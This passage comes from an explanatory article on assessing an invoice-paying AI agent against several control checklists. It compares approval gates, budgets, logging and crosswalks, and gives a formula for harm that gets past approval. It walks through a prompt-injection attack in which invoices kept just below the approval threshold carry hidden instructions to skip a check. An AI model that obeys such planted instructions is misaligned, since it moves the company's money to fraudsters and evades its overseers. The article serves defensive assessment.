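Two of the three authors work for Kyvvu, a company developing such an engine. Agents call Kyvvu's version before each step. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a check provides no guarantee if an agent can skip it, so a buyer should ask what happens when an agent acts without calling the engine, which a test like guardscope's could show.

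A company with one payment agent could get much of the benefit from two fixed rules. The payment software could add up payments against the same invoice and require approval once the total exceeds $5,000. The email tool could refuse any message containing another supplier's account number. A general engine makes more sense for a company with so many agents sharing data that nobody could list the dangerous combinations by hand.

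## One payment agent assessed against all the checklists

Suppose the company has built the payment agent and wants to know whether it passes the checklists. The agent pays invoices of up to 5,000 euros without approval. For larger invoices, the payment software holds the transfer until a clerk approves it. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, uses the same threshold for an imaginary procurement agent, but notes that the figure is illustrative and that neither ISO nor NIST implies it. None of the checklists sets a threshold either, so the company has to justify its own.

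| Control | What the payment agent has |
|---|---|
| Input and output filters | A filter on emails to suppliers, but none on incoming invoices |
| Tool permissions | Sandboxed tools, read-only supplier records, payments only to accounts in those records, and an alert if the agent tries to reach another system |
| Budgets | A cap on each run's time and tokens, but no limit on the number or total of daily payments |
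| Intent check | None |
| Approval gate | A clerk's approval above 5,000 euros, based on the agent's summary |
| Approver competence | No training in the agent's typical errors |
| Logging | Every tool call and approval, in a database that administrators can edit |
| Kill switch | A tested button that stops the agent and any queued payments |
| Outside testing | None; only the developers have tested it |

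### The verdicts

The next table shows whether each document requires or recommends a control, and whether the agent passes. The column for AISVS, OWASP's verification standard, assumes Level 2, the minimum that OWASP advises for most production systems. It follows the April draft where the exact wording matters. For AIUC-1, "recommended" includes optional requirements and supplemental controls. "Absent" means the document's main provisions on guardrails and oversight don't specifically require or recommend the control. The last column applies Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act as if the agent were high-risk, which it probably isn't.

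| Control | OWASP Top 10 | AISVS | AIUC-1 | Six agencies | Australia | Singapore | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Recommended: fail | Required: fail | Recommended: fail | Recommended: fail | Required: fail | Recommended: fail | Absent |
| Tool permissions | Recommended: pass | Required: pass | Required: pass | Recommended: pass | Required: pass | Recommended: pass | Absent |
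| Budgets | Recommended: fail | Required: fail | Required: fail | Recommended: pass | Absent | Recommended: fail | Absent |
| Intent check | Recommended: fail | Required: fail | Absent | Recommended: fail | Absent | Recommended: fail | Absent |
| Approval gate | Recommended: fail | Required: fail | Recommended: pass | Recommended: pass | Recommended: pass | Recommended: pass | Absent |
| Approver competence | Recommended: fail | Absent | Absent | Recommended: fail | Absent | Recommended: fail | Required: fail |
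| Logging | Recommended: fail | Required: fail | Required: pass | Recommended: pass | Required: pass | Recommended: pass | Required: pass |
| Kill switch | Recommended: pass | Required: pass | Recommended: pass | Recommended: pass | Required: pass | Recommended: pass | Required: pass |
| Outside testing | Absent | Absent | Required: fail | Recommended: fail | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The agent fails at least one item in every column, but the consequences differ. It would fail an AISVS assessment, would not earn an AIUC-1 certificate and would not meet an Australian "must" requirement. The Top 10, the six agencies' guidance and Singapore's framework have no passing mark, so failing an item there only shows the company what to improve. The six agencies would probably object to using an agent for payments at all, because they advise using agents only for low-risk tasks.

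The effort needed to pass also differs. To pass AIUC-1, the company could add a limit on how often the agent pays, submit to outside tests and keep its current approval threshold. To pass AISVS, it would have to require a person to approve every payment, among other changes.

The European column is mostly empty because Articles 14 and 26 concern the people who oversee a system more than the software around it. The European Commission's text of Article 14 also limits oversight to risks to "health, safety or fundamental rights". A payment to a fraudster is mainly a financial loss, so even a provider that followed Article 14 closely might do little to prevent it.

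### Why the verdicts differ

The approval gate fails under AISVS because the standard requires approval for financial transfers and sets no minimum amount. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners let designers or operators decide which actions need approval, so a threshold of 5,000 euros is acceptable if the company can justify it. Singapore's IMDA counts every payment as irreversible, but the agent fits one of its levels of oversight, which requires approval only above a set amount.

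The agent's result under the OWASP Top 10 depends on the assessor. The list calls for human confirmation of high-impact actions and gives transfers as an example, so a strict assessor would fail a gate that doesn't cover small payments. LatticeFlow's automated check would pass the same gate if the company listed only payments above 5,000 euros as high-risk.

Although the agent passes this row for Australia, the Australian Government's *Agentic AI addendum* also calls for a human in or on the loop, with real-time monitoring. Nobody approves or watches payments below 5,000 euros, so a department that used this agent would have to assign someone to watch them or extend the approval gate to cover them.

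In the logging row, the agent's log database passes under five documents and fails under two. The April draft of *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* requires tamper-evident records at Level 2, OWASP's Top 10 recommends them, and AIUC-1 treats them as supplemental. The stricter verdict is better because an administrator who colluded with a supplier could delete a payment from this log without leaving a trace.

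Only AIUC-1 requires outside testing. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* describes the standard's adversarial tests as attempts to manipulate an agent through injected prompts, poisoned tools or multi-step attacks. The company most needs to test its agent against multi-step attacks, because its limits apply to each payment separately.

### Many payments below the threshold

Suppose a dishonest supplier sends 12 invoices for 4,900 euros each in one day. Every invoice has its own number and a hidden instruction to skip the purchase-order check. If the agent follows the instructions, it pays 58,800 euros and the clerk receives no request. A rule that adds up payments against the same invoice would not help, because the invoice numbers differ.

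The budget row does not reliably cover this attack because the documents use "limit" in different senses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks. The agent's runs are short, so it passes, and all 12 payments go through.

AIUC-1 calls for rate limits and transaction caps. A rate limit of 100 payments a day might satisfy an auditor, but it would still let the agent send up to 500,000 euros a day without approval.

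AISVS comes closer with its running totals, but the April draft counts them "per request chain". If each email starts a new chain, the 12 payments never appear in the same total. At Level 3, the draft also limits the combined actions of a group of agents in a given period, but this limit counts calls rather than euros and is meant to keep agents from overloading other systems. AISVS blocks the attack only through its approval gate, so a company that adopts the budgets but keeps its own approval threshold remains exposed.

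The payment software can fix this by adding up unapproved payments by supplier and across the company, and holding the next one when either total reaches its limit. Koch suggests asking whether any given control accounts for what has built up over earlier steps. Asking this would expose the gap before an attacker found it.

The limit must hold the payment, not just raise an alert. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticises a Berkeley profile for agents on similar grounds. In that profile, crossing a threshold triggers a checkpoint, but by then the agent has already made the important decisions. An approval gate requires permission before the agent acts. Because both put a person at a threshold, an assessor could easily record them as the same control.

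### How crosswalks work and mislead

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another, so a company can reuse its work. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on May 25, is a crosswalk between AIUC-1 and the Top 10 for agents. A certified vendor can look up which of the ten risks its controls address, and a team worried about one risk can find the related AIUC-1 requirements.

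OWASP also identifies eight areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, including agent identity, containment while the agent runs, monitoring of the system's architecture, proof of where components came from, and checks on data formats. These gaps are the most useful part of the crosswalk for a certified vendor because they show what to work on next.

The matches are easier to misread, because two items can concern the same danger but require different things. One way to check a match is to use Koch's method, which breaks a control into seven parts: who acts, the type of action, what the action affects, the precondition, the decision, the evidence and the accountable owner. Koch designed the method to turn broad governance standards into working controls, but it can also show where two matched items differ.

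Tool misuse (ASI02) in the Top 10 and unsafe tool calls (D003) in AIUC-1 are a natural pair. For the payment agent, they differ in at least four of the seven parts:

| Part | OWASP's advice on ASI02 | AIUC-1's core controls in D003 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | High-impact actions, such as transfers | Tool calls in general |
| Precondition | A person has seen a plan or dry run and confirmed it | The values are valid and within the limits |
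| Decision | Hold the action until the person confirms | Software allows or rejects the call |
| Evidence | None specified | Settings, limits and records of tool calls |

A vendor could therefore satisfy D003, find ASI02 beside it in a crosswalk and mark tool misuse as covered, even though no person ever confirms a payment. OWASP's summary of the gaps wouldn't alert a reader to this problem, because it doesn't mention human approval.

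The sources also describe kill switches differently. Open Cybersecurity, an unofficial guide to AIUC-1, describes C009 as controls that let the end user pause, stop and redirect the agent. SC Media describes the kill switches in OWASP's advice as a way to revoke compromised tools or agent connections across deployments. A pause button on the clerk's screen could meet the first description, but it wouldn't stop ten other agents from using the same compromised payment tool.

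Matches between checklists also can't safely be chained together. OWASP presents AISVS as the detailed controls for the Top 10, and the crosswalk connects the Top 10 to AIUC-1, but an agent with AIUC-1 certification doesn't necessarily meet most of AISVS. With a rate limit and outside tests, the payment agent could earn the certificate and still fail the AISVS approval gate, which applies even at Level 1.

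AIUC issued a new release in July, two months after the crosswalk. Before relying on a match, an assessor should check the current text of both items and note which parts are optional and what evidence each item requires. If the items require different evidence, the company has to collect both kinds.

### Why a score of 90% can mislead

Companies often reduce a checklist to a percentage. All the numbers in the calculations below are invented.

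Suppose a checklist has 20 items of equal weight and a payment agent meets 18 of them:

**18 / 20 = 90%**

The two missing items are a written AI policy and an approval gate on payments. A rival agent has the gate but lacks five documents, so it scores 75%. A buyer who compared the scores would choose the agent that can pay out the entire bank balance without human approval.

Giving the gate more weight ranks the two agents correctly, but the agent without the gate could still pass. If the gate counts five times as much as any other item, the total is 24 points. The agent without the gate scores 18, or 75%, and the rival scores 19, or 79%, so both would clear a passing mark of 70%. An average lets many small strengths make up for one serious weakness, so the company needs some items that the agent must pass whatever its total.

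Scores based on test results can have the same problem, although test results are much better evidence than ticks. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a Risk Coverage Score that combines the results of many test scenarios, such as how quickly the safeguards detected an attack and whether they contained it. If the agent contains 49 minor attacks but not the one that drains the account, a combined score can still look excellent unless the scoring treats that failure separately.

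### How much harm an approval gate lets through

A gate can fail in two ways: the harmful action may never reach it, or the approver may accept the action. If a share *c* of harmful actions reaches the gate and approvers stop a share *d* of those, the share that gets through is:

**1 − c·d**

With *c* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.5, this is 1 − 0.45, or 55%. Out of 100 harmful actions, 90 reach the approver, who stops 45 and approves the other 45. The remaining 10 go through without review. Under a checklist, this gate would count as present, and its 90% coverage may well count as good, even though more than half of the harmful actions get past it.

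Closing the coverage gap would reduce the figure only from 55% to 50%. Raising the approvers' success rate from 50% to 80% instead would reduce it to 28%. Better approval screens would therefore help this company more than new hooks, but a company with careful approvers and poor coverage would benefit more from the hooks.

The payment agent's threshold lowers *c*. Suppose that of 100 wrong payments, 60 are for 2,000 euros and 40 are for 20,000 euros. Only the 40 large ones reach the clerk, who stops half of them, so 80% of the wrong payments go through. The share of money that goes through is smaller, at about 57%, because the clerk stops 400,000 of the 920,000 euros. A threshold makes sense when most of the money is in large payments, unless attackers know about it and split their invoices.

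If the company follows AISVS and sends every payment to the clerk, *c* rises to 1. If the clerk stayed as careful as before, 50% would get through. But if the extra requests tired the clerk and lowered *d* to 0.2, 80% would get through by both number and value, and the company would lose more money than it did with the threshold. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the refusal rate was even lower than 0.2, so the company can't assume that more approvals mean more protection.

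The formula treats all harmful actions that reach the approver as equally easy to spot. But a clerk will catch a misplaced decimal point more often than a forged invoice, and an attacker will choose the forgery. The company should therefore calculate the result separately for honest errors and for fraud.

### A defensible assessment procedure

To set the scope of the assessment, the company should first record the versions of the model, prompt, tools and payment software; the accounts the agent can reach; and the people who approve its requests. It should also record the version of each checklist it uses. A result for the software alone gives little information about *d*, which depends on the clerk.

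The next step is a complete list of what the agent can do. Khan and colleagues recommend going through each stage of the agent's cycle, listing the tools available there and linking each capability to a risk and a concrete scenario. In their healthcare example, access to patient records leads to a summary that reveals who a patient is. For the payment agent, the list could look like this, with illustrative limits:

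| Action | What could go wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | A hidden instruction redirects the agent | An input filter, with no approval |
| Look up a supplier | The agent retrieves another supplier's details | Read-only access to the matching record |
| Email a supplier | The email discloses another supplier's bank details | Software blocks other suppliers' account numbers |
| Make a payment | The sum, the account or the reason is wrong | A clerk's approval above 5,000 euros, or when unapproved payments reach a set total |

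The company should base its thresholds on the loss it can bear. The most the agent can lose without approval is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices. If the company can bear a loss of 20,000 euros and reviews its payments every five working days, the daily limit should be 4,000 euros. The agent can now send more than that in a single payment, so the company would have to lower its threshold or review payments more often.

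Some controls then become must-pass items. Koch's criteria help to decide which of them software should enforce before the agent acts. They favour rules that are precise, that software can check in advance and that prevent harm which is hard to undo. "Pay only approved suppliers" meets all three. "Treat suppliers fairly" doesn't, and belongs in a periodic audit by people. For the payment agent, a reasonable set would be:

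- the payment software refuses any payment above the threshold without a verified approval
- the software holds further payments when the total of unapproved ones reaches its limit
- the agent can't change suppliers' bank details
- the clerk sees the account number and amount from the payment request itself
- one action stops the agent and its queued payments

The agent described above passes the first, third and fifth items. It fails the second because it has no daily payment limit, and the fourth because the clerk relies on the agent's summary. Under this procedure it isn't ready, regardless of its other scores.

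Each must-pass item needs named evidence and an owner. For a similar approval gate, Koch lists an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and a log that nobody can alter. These show that the gate worked on a particular payment. The assessor should also try to send an unapproved payment and confirm in the bank's records that no money moved. A policy document stating who may approve payments should never be enough on its own for a must-pass item.

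Testers would get the values for the formula by planting bad requests. To estimate *c*, they would connect the agent to a test bank, send harmful payments by every route they can find, including batches below the threshold, and count how many the gate holds. To estimate *d*, they would plant bad invoices in the clerk's normal work over several weeks, about as rarely as real errors occur, and block the final transfer.

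A small number of planted requests gives only a rough estimate of *d*. If the clerk stops 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%. The company should use the lower end of that interval when it sets its limits. It should also tell staff that it runs these tests, and use the results to improve the screen or the workload before blaming the clerk.

Finally, the company should decide in advance which changes invalidate which results. A new model or prompt requires repeating the injection tests. If a developer adds a tool for refunds, the list of actions and the estimate of *c* are both out of date. A higher threshold changes both *c* and the possible loss. A new clerk, or the same clerk with twice as many invoices, requires a new estimate of *d*, even if the software has not changed.
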